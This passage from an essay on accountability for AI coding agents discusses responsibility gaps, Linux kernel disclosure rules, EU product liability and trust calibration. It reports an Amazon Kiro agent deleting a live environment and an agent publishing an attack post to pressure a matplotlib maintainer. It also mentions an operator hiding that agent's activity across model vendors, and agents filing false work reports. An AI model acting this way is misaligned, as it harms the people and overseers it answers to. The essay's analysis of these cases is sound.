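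Aleti and colleagues come close to this view when they ask for responsibility that is "clearly assigned and enforceable". But they list accountability among the agent's qualities, and no agent can assign or enforce responsibility. Teams, contracts and courts do that. One company could make clear who is responsible for an agent's work while another company using the same agent has no such arrangement.

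### Which parts an agent can fill

An agent can do much of the explaining by supplying records and reasons and answering questions about them, though its answers need checking.

It is harder to make an agent face consequences. After a bad payment patch, the shop can withdraw the agent's permission to change the checkout, or the vendor can retrain the model. Both make a repeat less likely, so someone who cares only about future behaviour might call them sanctions. But a sanction usually also works in advance, since a developer who expects to answer for her code takes more care while writing it. An agent whose session ends with the pull request has nothing at stake in next month's review. Training can make it behave as carefully as if it did, and that may be enough if the aim is only to prevent faults.

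An AI agent can't fully make up for its mistakes. It can write the corrected patch, but it has no money for refunds and no authority to promise customers anything. So even on the most generous view of the agent's accountability, a person or a company has to take on part of it.

### The developer who approves 3,000 lines

Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's checkout in a single pull request of 3,000 lines. The developer who has to approve it can carefully review about 300 lines an hour, so the whole review would take ten hours. She has two hours before the release tomorrow. She reads the payment functions, skims the rest, sees that the tests pass and approves the request. A week later, a rounding error in a file she skimmed turns out to have overcharged several hundred customers.

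The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, an argument that Ryan rejects. Matthias held that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control it, and that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine fully can.

Matthias's argument doesn't fully fit the developer's case. She didn't have to predict what the agent would do, because the 3,000 lines were finished and the rounding error was already in them, but she lacked the time to find it. The argument applies better to an agent that runs commands on a live system, where the damage can happen before anyone has read the command.

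In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Melo applies the idea to coding agents. The developer remains formally responsible for the change, but an agent may spread its work over more steps than she can realistically inspect, so her review becomes largely nominal.

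Whether our developer is in a moral crumple zone depends on what else she could have done. If she could have asked for ten smaller changes but approved the large one because that was easier, she deserves much of the blame. If her manager ordered the release and refused to delay it, she deserves much less. Either way, she should have said which files she hadn't read.

| Party | What it could control | What it can fairly answer for |
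|---|---|---|
| Developer | Her vote, and what she said about her review | Approving unread code as if she had read it |
| Manager | The deadline, the number of reviewers, limits on size | A review load that nobody could carry |
| Vendor | The model, the harness, the claims in its advertising | Faults it knew about and didn't disclose |
| Shop | Whether to use the agent on the checkout at all | Refunds, whoever made the mistake |

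### Assigning responsibility by rule

The last row is the usual reply to Matthias. A society can decide who is responsible for a machine, rather than having to discover it. Employers commonly have to pay for harm their staff cause at work, even when the employer couldn't have foreseen it. A rule that whoever deploys an agent pays for its mistakes would fill the gap in the same way.

It seems fair to make the shop pay for an error it couldn't have predicted, since it chose to use the agent, profits from it and can buy insurance. But blaming the developer for the same error is fair only if she could have prevented it. Melo writes that responsibility is "fair and effective only when it is matched by control". Punishing a reviewer who had no time to read the code is also ineffective, because it won't give the next reviewer more time.

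A team can check whether its reviewers have time to read all the code they are responsible for. Suppose four developers each spend 20 hours a week on review and read 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 24,000 lines a week. If their agents produce 60,000, then 36,000 lines go in unread, and a rule that makes reviewers responsible for every line is impossible to follow for 60 per cent of the code. The team could accept fewer changes, or it could openly decide to rely on tests alone for certain kinds of code, in which case whoever made that decision answers for it.

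Control takes more than time, and Melo wants developers to be able to see why an agent acted, interrupt it and reverse what it did. They also need to stay alert. Melo cites earlier research in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more confident that it was secure. A reviewer who is overconfident in this way can stop a bad patch but sees no reason to.

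### What accountability does in code review

Adam Alami, Victor Vadmand Jensen and Neil Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, studied why developers feel answerable for their code. They interviewed 16 software engineers and found four motives: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the code and concern for their reputation. They then ran focus groups that reviewed code, first with colleagues and then with the help of a language model.

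When colleagues reviewed the code, responsibility moved from the author to the group, whose members came to treat the code's quality as a shared concern. Using a language model as the reviewer disrupted this. Participants could use the model's comments, but they didn't feel accountable to it.

The study is small, and the AI in it was the reviewer. In teams that use coding agents, the AI is more often the author and a human reviews its code. The result is still relevant to both arrangements. All four motives belong to someone who cares how the code reflects on her. If an agent writes the change, the author lacks that concern, and the human reviewer has to supply it for code she didn't write. If a second agent reviews the change, it may catch faults, but neither agent has a reputation to lose.

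Developers who use agents say they still consider themselves accountable. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analysed the writings of four prominent early adopters from 2025 and then surveyed practitioners in 2026. The early adopters kept decisions about architecture for themselves and let agents draft specifications or suggest alternatives. By 2026 agents were much more involved, but accountability still rested fundamentally with humans. Ververs and colleagues call the work exploratory and claim no statistical generality. The study also relies on developers' descriptions of their own role, which may differ from what happens to them after an outage.

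### What a sign-off certifies

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to settle who answers for a contribution without relying on employment contracts. Many use the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the Linux kernel project adopted in 2004. A contributor accepts it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with her name and email address to the commit. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own lines, so the commit records who vouched for it.

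In the certificate, the contributor states that she wrote the code, that it builds on work whose licence allows her to submit it, or that she received it from someone who made the same certification. She also accepts that the record is public. She does not promise that the code works.

The origin of agent-written code is harder to certify than its quality. A careful reviewer can find a rounding error by reading the code, but she can't tell that way whether twenty lines closely follow a program in the model's training data that she has never seen. When she signs off, she takes responsibility for something she has little means of checking, which is another case of the mismatch between responsibility and control.

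### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel community's debate about AI grew sharper after an incident involving Sasha Levin, a maintainer who works at Nvidia. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, Levin submitted a patch for version 6.15 without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, including the description. The patch worked but slowed the kernel down, which reviewers missed. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, conceded that nobody had reviewed it properly, partly because it wasn't labeled as AI-written.

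Levin later drafted the project's policy. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces it to a meeting in late 2025, where maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The human submitter has to review all the generated code, check the licences, sign off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An agent that finds a bug must state what it couldn't build or test, and must never send a report itself.

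The disclosure policy originally called for an "Assisted-by" line that named the agent and the model version. In a reply on the kernel mailing list, Jonathan Corbet (2026) recalled that this detail was meant to help the project find the commits a model had contributed to if a court ruled against that model on copyright, or if it proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Other developers objected that the line gave AI companies free advertising, and a revision in July 2026 proposed shortening it to "LLM". Corbet said at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before applying patches.

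In October the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the development of version 7.3, or about 10 per cent, had the line. One maintainer guessed that 90 per cent of contributors used language models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a contributor may use a model only to look something up, but few people at the meeting believed the line identified most AI-assisted work.

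Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, wanted to replace it with another form of required disclosure. He argued that people learn from a rule what the project expects, which has value even if some of them cheat. Torvalds answered that by the same logic the project should ban compilers, since anyone who can't write assembly code doesn't understand the machine. He added, "I expect people to understand what they are doing."

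The comparison with compilers is weak. A compiler translates what the programmer wrote, whereas an agent constantly makes choices about which features to build, and the programmer has to check them. Torvalds's argument about understanding is stronger, because the duty to understand a patch is the same whichever tool wrote it and whether or not it is labeled.

His own work suggests that this standard is hard to apply. That month he used language models on a bug in code that he said was too obscure for him to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and exposed three more, all dating from 2013. He may well have understood the code by the end, but the test is what would convince anyone else.

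Dropping the line also makes faults harder to investigate later. The maintainers suggested that contributors describe their use of AI in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see it there, but it isn't part of the permanent description of each change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that if serious defects appear, nobody will readily know whether AI-generated code introduced them. The post speculates about corporate motives, but this complaint is sound, even though the project will still know which person to ask.

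The sign-off also works better for people the project knows. A long-standing maintainer who submits careless code loses the confidence of colleagues she will need later. A first-time contributor, of whom version 7.3 had nearly 800, can simply leave. Torvalds proposed giving low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor their tools, and making it harder for newcomers to contribute. This would protect the maintainers' time, but it would also hold back newcomers who would have done the work properly.

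### Projects with other rules

The graphics project Mesa requires contributors to understand any generated code they submit, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans For AI Tool* (2026). That is close to Torvalds's position. The operating system NetBSD has banned AI-generated code since 2024 because it considers the code's origin suspect. *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that System76 has banned AI content from its COSMIC desktop environment. It also says that NetBSD raised $120,000 in donations against a target of $50,000, so NetBSD's ban has not stopped people from donating.

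Under a ban, contributors don't have to certify the origin of code when they can't check it. But a ban depends on honesty as much as Linux's label did. NetBSD has no dependable way to detect when a contributor lies about using an agent, and its remedy, like every project's, is to stop accepting her work. A rule like Mesa's is easier to enforce, because a maintainer can ask a contributor why she chose a particular lock or data structure and see whether she can answer. This questioning works best in a live conversation, since she could otherwise pass the question to her agent.

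### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

These rules cover code that a person can read before it takes effect. In December 2025 an agent acted on a live system at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and the dispute that followed was largely about who was to blame.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter, and includes AWS's response. AWS and the four sources disagree more about the cause than about the events.

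| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The outage | A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours | Only AWS Cost Explorer failed, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| Kiro's part | The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | It was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
| Permissions | The agent had its operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
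| Another incident | It involved a second tool, Amazon Q Developer | It affected no customer-facing AWS service |

Some later reports differ from AWS's account. TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* says AWS blamed the outages on its AI tools, but AWS expressly denies that the tools caused them. Clubic's *Problème IA ou humain ?* says the failure affected two Chinese regions, but AWS says it affected one.

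In that statement AWS attributes the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". User error is a plausible cause, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions. But an outage can have more than one cause, so this doesn't rule out AI as another. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. That is true, but judging the agent's role requires knowing how likely an engineer with the same permissions would have been to solve the problem by deleting everything. Amazon also said that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools. Comparing error rates is the right approach, but outsiders would need the underlying figures to assess the claim.

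Both sides' accounts also call for some caution. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in clearing the tool of blame. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and according to Clubic, several of the employees the newspaper interviewed doubted that the tools were useful in their work. Amazon's postmortem is internal, so nobody outside the company can check how Kiro came to choose deletion.

Calling the incident "user error" blames the engineer. He may deserve some of the blame, since Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, and one senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". But the employer usually decides whether changes to live systems need a second approval. Amazon made that decision here, and afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to those systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with user error.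 The new rule is consistent with an access problem, but it suggests that the company's procedures were partly to blame, not only one man's settings. Amazon had also set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Clubic suspects that this pressure encouraged risky use, which is possible but unproven.

The new procedures suggest that Amazon, whatever it told the press, looked for causes higher in the company as well as in the engineer's actions. If he alone had taken the blame, this would be a fair example of Elish's crumple zone.

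### What the law says

Courts can decide who pays for harm caused by an AI agent without deciding whether it is a moral agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software, and lawyers long disagreed about whether it covered any.

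The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A manufacturer that wasn't careless is still liable if a defect in its product causes certain kinds of harm. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company that sells a faulty insulin pump therefore can't avoid liability by showing that an agent wrote the dosing code or that the company's reviewers did their best.

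The directive also deals with the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a program. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A company that keeps no record of how its agents changed the code may have trouble defending itself.

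But only individuals can claim under the law, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. The customers whom the shop charged twice and the businesses that lost access to AWS Cost Explorer would have to rely on their contracts, or on consumer and payment law.

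The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who signs off a kernel patch is not liable under it. A company that builds the kernel into a router and sells it can be liable for a defect that came from the volunteer's code. This roughly matches the argument about paying, since the company profits from the router and can test it before sale.

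The liability of the agent's vendor is less clear. A coding agent is software, so the directive can apply to it. But if agent-written code in an insulin pump injures a patient, the patient's most obvious claim is against the pump's maker, which would have to rely on its contract with the vendor to recover the money. Vendors can limit their liability to business customers in such contracts, but neither the vendor nor the maker can use a contract to limit the patient's rights under the directive. The directive makes the manufacturer liable, not its employees, so the developer who approved the code isn't liable under it. The employer can still discipline the developer, and the directive doesn't cover whether that is fair.

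## Should an AI agent count as a member of the team?

Many researchers describe AI agents as teammates, even though an agent can't refund a customer or answer to a court. Aleti and colleagues report that researchers increasingly treat agents as team members, where they used to treat them as separate coding tools. Aleti and colleagues also prefer to see AI software engineers work in teams with people rather than replace them. Collaboration, including negotiation, is one of their conditions for calling an agent a software engineer.

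The strongest case for counting an agent as a team member rests on its daily work. When the online shop's agent fixes the delivery charge, it takes an issue from the same list as everyone else, revises its patch after a reviewer comments, and writes code that the others will have to maintain. Melo writes that once an agent gathers the background to an issue, edits several files, updates the tests and opens a pull request, the work begins to resemble collaboration more than the use of a tool.

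Hassan and colleagues want people and agents to make requests of each other. In their scheme, people give an agent a written brief, and the agent can ask them for advice. When it finishes, it submits evidence that the change is ready to merge, and people record their decision. Hassan and colleagues would also prefer an agent that quickly learns a team's ways to a brilliant one that fails outside its specialty, and many managers choose between job candidates the same way. A team that has to brief an agent, answer its questions and plan around its mistakes might well consider it a member.

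### Three claims in one word

People who call an agent a teammate may be making any of three claims, and each needs different support.

| Claim | What it means for the shop's agent | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | It already takes tasks, coordinates and responds to review as developers do | Records of its work |
| Design goal | Its makers should build it to do these things well | Evidence that teams then produce better software |
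| Normative | The team should give it a member's standing, such as a say in decisions, credit and a fair hearing | An argument that it can have a member's rights and duties |

Describing agents as team members is partly accurate, since they take part in pull requests and review. But Li and colleagues, who put "AI teammates" in their title, found a developer who submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, compared with 176 without one over three years. That looks more like one developer working with a very fast machine than a team gaining a colleague.

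Membership in a team depends on what people owe each other as well as on the work they do. So even if AI agents worked exactly like members, it wouldn't follow that they should count as members. A developer on parental leave does no work for months and is still a member of the team, while a contractor who writes half the code may not be.

Most researchers who call AI agents "teammates" don't argue that agents should count as members of the team. Melo and Hassan and colleagues are defending design goals. Melo wants AI teammates that leave people in control, and Hassan and colleagues write that software goals involve values and risks that require "accountable human ownership". Aleti and colleagues come closer to arguing for membership, because an agent that negotiates needs some say in the result, but they don't say what standing it would have.

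### Shared goals and a stake in the outcome

In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass compared robots with the description of a good teammate in research on human teams, which includes sharing the group's goal and understanding the work in a similar way. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them.

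Coding agents have a version of this problem. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) points out that teams never wrote down everything they wanted, because colleagues filled the gaps. A developer who reads "free delivery from 50 euros" may remember a meeting in which the sales department said that vouchers don't count. An agent has only its instructions and its training, so it guesses, and the result looks complete even when the guess is wrong. It could ask whoever assigned the issue, but that person may not know the answer either. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) helps explain why teams leave so much unwritten. People learn to collaborate early in life, and adults seldom notice these skills until they break down.

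As a remedy, Tacheny and colleagues propose that a small group write down and review the intent of each change before an agent builds anything. About ten employees of the software company Ni2, where Tacheny works, have used the method since early 2026 and opened 19 changes with it. Most of them describe it positively, but the researchers have not yet run their planned controlled experiment. The method is also a strange way to treat what the paper calls "full-fledged team members", because only one person may operate the agents that change the product, and an assistant agent's suggestions count only after a person writes them into the shared statement of intent.

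Some developers nevertheless feel that an agent understands them. Ververs and colleagues asked agent users to rate the best mutual understanding they had reached while pair programming with a person, and the best they had reached with an agent. Among the 140 who could compare the two, about as many rated the agent higher as rated the person higher. This doesn't fit the rejection that Groom and Nass expected. But those who rated the person higher had more pair programming experience on average, so some of the others may never have had a very good human partner. A developer can also feel understood by an agent that has misread the voucher rule.

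The agent's lack of a stake in the product is harder to remedy with documents. Not every team member needs one, since plenty of people work for the pay and don't much care about delivery charges. But someone with a stake may notice on a Saturday that customers are complaining, even though nobody asked her to check. A stake also gives people a reason to hide their mistakes, but the false work reports in recent studies make it doubtful that agents are more candid for lacking one. An agent can do useful work for a team without sharing the team's hopes for the product, provided that some person on the team cares how it turns out.

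### Obligations in both directions

A developer must answer to her colleagues for her mistakes, and they owe her help when she is stuck and credit when she succeeds. Neither kind of obligation seems to exist between a team and its AI agent.

Díaz and colleagues suggest that when agents take on whole goals, accountability becomes "contractual", meaning the team judges the work against a written specification. The specification can show whether the agent's patch did what the team asked for, but it doesn't enable the agent to make up for a failure, as a supplier under an ordinary contract would have to.

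On the other hand, if the shop replaces its agent with a cheaper one halfway through a task, the developers may be annoyed, but it isn't clear that anyone has wronged the agent. That might change if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, but the reason would be those interests, not their ability to fix a checkout.

A defender can reply that membership comes in degrees. Project managers often use a RACI chart, which lists who does each task (responsible), who answers for it (accountable), who gives advice (consulted) and who has to know about it (informed). Ververs and colleagues applied the chart to their four early adopters of 2025. The agents did some tasks, shared others with the developer, gave advice and received information, but they were never accountable for anything.

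This is a better description than either "teammate" or "tool" because it specifies which parts of membership the agent has. But using it means accepting most of the objection. A colleague who never answered for anything would soon lose their place on the team, and even a junior developer with little authority answers for her own work.

### Powerful tools under human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the goal of designing AI as a teammate. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argued that designers can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. For example, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer sees a preview and decides what to photograph. Shneiderman wants designers to build powerful tools like this, for which people remain responsible, instead of artificial colleagues.

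The practical difference between a teammate and a tool is smaller than it sounds. Melo asks for agents whose work developers can inspect, interrupt and reverse, and a good tool offers the same. If the shop's agent shows its planned change to the checkout before making it and lets the developer undo it afterwards, Melo and Shneiderman both get most of what they want.

They could still disagree about initiative. Suppose a human colleague fixing the delivery charge finds a file of passwords that anyone can read, and moves it somewhere safe. Her colleagues would probably thank her. An agent that did the same without asking would exceed its authority and might break a live system that reads the file. Shneiderman's view is better here, since it would have the agent report the file and leave it alone.

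Designers can build useful disagreement into an AI agent without giving it a say in what the team does. If a developer tells the agent to delete a failing test so that she can release on time, it should object before it obeys. Cases like this strengthen the argument for treating the agent as a teammate, but a compiler, which nobody considers a team member, also refuses to build certain kinds of faulty program.

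Calling the agent a tool doesn't give anyone control over it. A developer with two hours to approve 3,000 lines of code has the same difficulty reviewing them whatever she calls the system that wrote them. Shneiderman's argument supports previews, limits and ways to undo changes, and a team doesn't get these just by renaming the agent.

### Whose labour is it?

In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) makes a moral argument against describing AI as a partner. To collaborate means to labour together, so he asks whose labour the AI contributes. With ordinary software, the people who make the tool and the people who use it both get credit and pay for their work. AI systems usually also depend on people who label training data, many of whom live in poor countries and earn very little. Sarkar cites *Time* magazine's report that Kenyan workers earned less than 2 dollars an hour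 for labelling that helped ChatGPT filter out toxic text.

He argues that crediting the AI as a collaborator takes credit from these workers and makes it easier to ignore how companies treat them. He concludes that "human-AI collaboration" is really remote, disguised collaboration between humans, and that people should call AI a tool.

The complaint about the workers is serious and applies to coding agents, which also depend heavily on code that programmers published. Some of that code is licensed for wide reuse, but Sarkar notes that companies have strong incentives to use data without proper licences too.

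Sarkar's remedy doesn't follow so easily. People who call something a tool also tend to forget who made it. Sarkar says nobody speaks of a collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer, but nobody thinks about the miners who dug up the iron either. By his own account, the ordinary picture of a tool includes only a maker and a user, so it leaves out the data labellers too. Paying them properly and naming their contribution would help them whether AI is called a tool or a collaborator. Sarkar admits that new terminology won't solve all the problems he describes.

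He also argues that a collaborator should behave like a human one in all important respects, and that AI almost certainly didn't in 2023. He expected this to change with better training. If AI did come to behave that way but companies still underpaid the labellers, his moral complaint would be just as strong. The complaint is therefore a reason to treat those workers better, but it is little help in judging whether an agent can do a team member's job.

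Sarkar accepts that people who speak of collaboration with AI mean well, since they want to support users and offer an alternative to stories in which machines take everyone's job. That motive explains why Aleti and colleagues like the word "collaboration", but a company can call an agent a teammate and still lay off the people whose work the agent now does.

### Does the word raise trust?

A reviewer who thinks of an agent as a colleague might check its work less carefully than its record justifies. The best-known early test of this idea is *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), by Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon. In a laboratory experiment with 56 people, they gave some participants a team identity shared with a computer, and told some that their results depended on the computer's performance as well as their own.

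The people who believed they depended on the computer thought its information was better and followed it more. A team identity alone had no such effect. If the same is true of coding agents, a company may do little harm by renaming its agent "teammate". Paying a developer based on what she and the agent deliver together may do more harm, even if the company calls the agent a tool.

The experiment is a weak guide to code review. It is thirty years old, and it measured how far people followed a computer's advice, not how many faults they find in a patch or whom they blame for the ones they miss. It does suggest that researchers who study the label should vary the working arrangement separately. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of depending on an agent for the effect of the label.

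Ververs and colleagues defend using human terms for language models on the practical grounds that there may be no other workable way to talk about what the models do. They say that this view implies no philosophical position. They distinguish it from the views of people who reject such terms and people who replace them with quantities they can measure.

A word like "plan" works well for describing an agent. A developer who hears that the agent plans to change the checkout first and the tests afterwards can predict what it will do. The word "teammate" leads to worse predictions. She might expect the agent to remember last month's decision about vouchers, warn her about a problem outside its task, or feel bad about a careless patch. Some agents will do the first two if set up to. It would be safer to tell her which of these things the agent does than to let her infer them from the word.

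### How developers divide the work

Developers' own views are more specific than the debate about metaphors. Ververs and colleagues analysed the writings of four early adopters, all well-known programmers: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. The survey of practitioners ran in August and September 2026. Of the 413 people who answered at least one question, the researchers kept 242, excluding those who answered too little, gave the same answer throughout or failed an attention check. The remaining group included 171 agent users, 69 non-users and two people the researchers couldn't classify.

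The survey listed 19 tasks and asked who should do each one. The table shows the answers for eight of them.

| Task | Users: human (%) | Users: both equally (%) | Users: agent (%) | Non-users: agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what use of AI is acceptable | 90 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge that a change is ready to ship | 86 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Define what counts as evidence that it works | 73 | 16 | 11 | 6 |
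| Judge which information matters for a task | 46 | 26 | 28 | 7 |
| Review a change for gaps and risks | 36 | 28 | 36 | 18 |
| Split work into chunks a person can review | 27 | 30 | 43 | 14 |
| Implement and check with tests | 15 | 19 | 66 | 21 |
| Build throwaway prototypes | 4 | 12 | 84 | 38 |

Users want people to set the standards and agents to do much of the building. Review is evenly divided, even though it is how a team decides what to accept. However, only 6 per cent would leave the final judgement mainly or wholly to the agent. Users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers should answer for an agent's mistakes.

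The four programmers had said the same in 2025, though with different emphases. Ronacher held that ownership of code doesn't pass to the AI that wrote it. Willison held that a developer's duty is to deliver code they have proved to work. Hashimoto made the final judgement himself before shipping, while Steinberger kept control of the architecture and made selective checks.

Ververs and colleagues used the writings of four expert programmers to predict users' answers on 15 of the tasks. The answers matched 11 predictions, contradicted two and left two unclear. The four programmers had treated judging which information matters and splitting up the work as human tasks, but the users in 2026 wanted to share them with agents. The researchers believe better agents caused this change, and they may be right. But they compared four experts' writings with a survey of other people, so part of the apparent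 change could reflect who was in each group.

The sample is also limited because Ververs and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups. Of the respondents who named a country, 63 per cent worked in Germany, although their answers were close to everyone else's. The question about who should do a task records only what developers prefer, and a developer who believes she should make the final judgement can still approve whatever the agent sends her.

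The respondents also meant different things by "collaboration". Most assigned each step to a person, the agent or both, while some saw collaboration as covering the whole development process. Others described personal preferences without an engineering reason. Ververs and colleagues expect these differences to cause friction. A team could avoid some of it by agreeing on a table like the one above, without deciding whether the agent is a member.

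### The agent that attacked a maintainer

A team also needs some way to respond when a member behaves badly. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a patch to matplotlib, a Python charting library. The patch addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue", about a possible small speedup (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

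In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He explains in a follow-up that he refused it because the project requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers, and had reserved this issue for beginners. He had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have needed to implement it himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from the task. He writes that this effort is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents".

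So the patch was partly a way for the project to gain a member, and an agent could supply it without becoming one. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to merge. One reader commented that Shambaugh could have avoided the affair by rejecting the code for that reason. Perhaps he could have, but a human beginner would have learned something from the refusal, and the project would still have needed a rule for the next agent.

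It isn't certain that the agent decided on the attack. Shambaugh calls it autonomous, but he accepts that a person may have prompted the post or told the agent to retaliate. He also says the behaviour may have come from the file that defines the agent's personality, which the agent's software, OpenClaw, lets it rewrite.

The operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, this person called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator gave the agent its own accounts and switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

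Matplotlib's rules kept the agent's code out of the project but did much less about the attack. A human contributor who published such a post under her own name would risk her welcome in this project and probably in others. The agent had no future as a contributor to protect, and its operator stayed anonymous. Shambaugh, whose name was public, estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post directly. His estimate is only an impression, but it suggests that the penalty fell on him rather than on the agent or its operator.

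An anonymous person could have written the same post, so agents didn't create this weakness. But Shambaugh worries that someone who could once harass a few people might use a hundred agents to harass thousands. Running another agent takes much less effort than recruiting another angry person, though we can't tell from one incident how likely harassment on that scale is.

The case is also a poor model for a company with its own agent. MJ Rathbun was an outsider asking the matplotlib team to accept a patch, whereas the online shop knows who runs its agent and can withdraw the agent's permissions in a minute.

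Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* contrasts the affair with its own profession. It suggests, in the form of a question, that if agents began to sit exams for actuaries, other actuaries would quickly identify and discipline the agents' creators. An actuary has spent years qualifying and has a career to lose, so the profession can influence the agent's conduct through her. An open project could do something similar by extending the Linux kernel's rule to make the person who submits an agent's work responsible for the agent's conduct as well as its code. That person would count as the member of the team, with the agent as part of how she does her work.

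## How can developers' trust be matched to what an agent deserves?

Whoever submits an agent's work has to decide which parts to check and which to accept unread, and will decide badly if they trust the agent much more or less than it deserves. Engineers faced the same problem with autopilots and factory controls decades ago. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes three measures of how well a person's trust fits what a machine can do: calibration, resolution and specificity.

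### Three measures of fit

A developer's trust in an agent is well calibrated when it matches the agent's capability. If an agent gets 60 of every 100 patches right, a developer who expects about 60 has well-calibrated trust, one who expects 90 overtrusts the agent, and one who expects 30 undertrusts it. This resembles calibrated confidence in an agent, except that here the developer makes the estimate.

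Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the online shop tries three agents that get 30, 60 and 90 per cent of their patches right, and a developer expects 55, 60 and 65. She ranks them correctly and is exactly right about the middle one, but she would check the best agent's patches almost as closely as the worst one's.

Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. If an agent gets 95 per cent of help-page changes right and 60 per cent of payment changes, a developer who expects 80 per cent for both undertrusts it on help pages and overtrusts it on payments. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, a developer whose trust has high temporal specificity will check more patches the next morning, while one whose trust has low temporal specificity will carry on as before.

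Lee and See link overtrust to misuse, which is relying on a machine when one shouldn't, and undertrust to disuse, which is rejecting useful help. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. At the shop, merging a faulty refund patch unread would be misuse, and rewriting a hundred good help-page edits by hand would be disuse.

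People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily overtrust it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures in one condition, while the others caught 18.7 per cent. A team therefore can't calibrate its trust just by assigning reviews to its most suspicious member.

Trust can also be at the right level by luck. A developer who expects every new tool to get 60 per cent of its work right has well-calibrated trust in an agent that happens to do so. According to Baltes and colleagues, philosophers would call her trust well-grounded but not justified, because she has no evidence for it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes a stricter definition from research on automation, under which trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The stricter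 definition is more useful to a team, because a lucky guess will be wrong as soon as the agent improves or gets worse.

*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust calibration, measures overtrust and undertrust by subtracting an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, M, from an estimate of the user's trust, H. It warns the user of overtrust if H − M exceeds a threshold, and of undertrust if H − M falls below minus the threshold. With H = 0.9, M = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1, the user would get an overtrust warning. A designer can lower the threshold for riskier work. The method requires both estimates to be on the same scale, and teams usually lack a good estimate of M.

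### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered its single-choice question about how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their own workflow.

| Answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|
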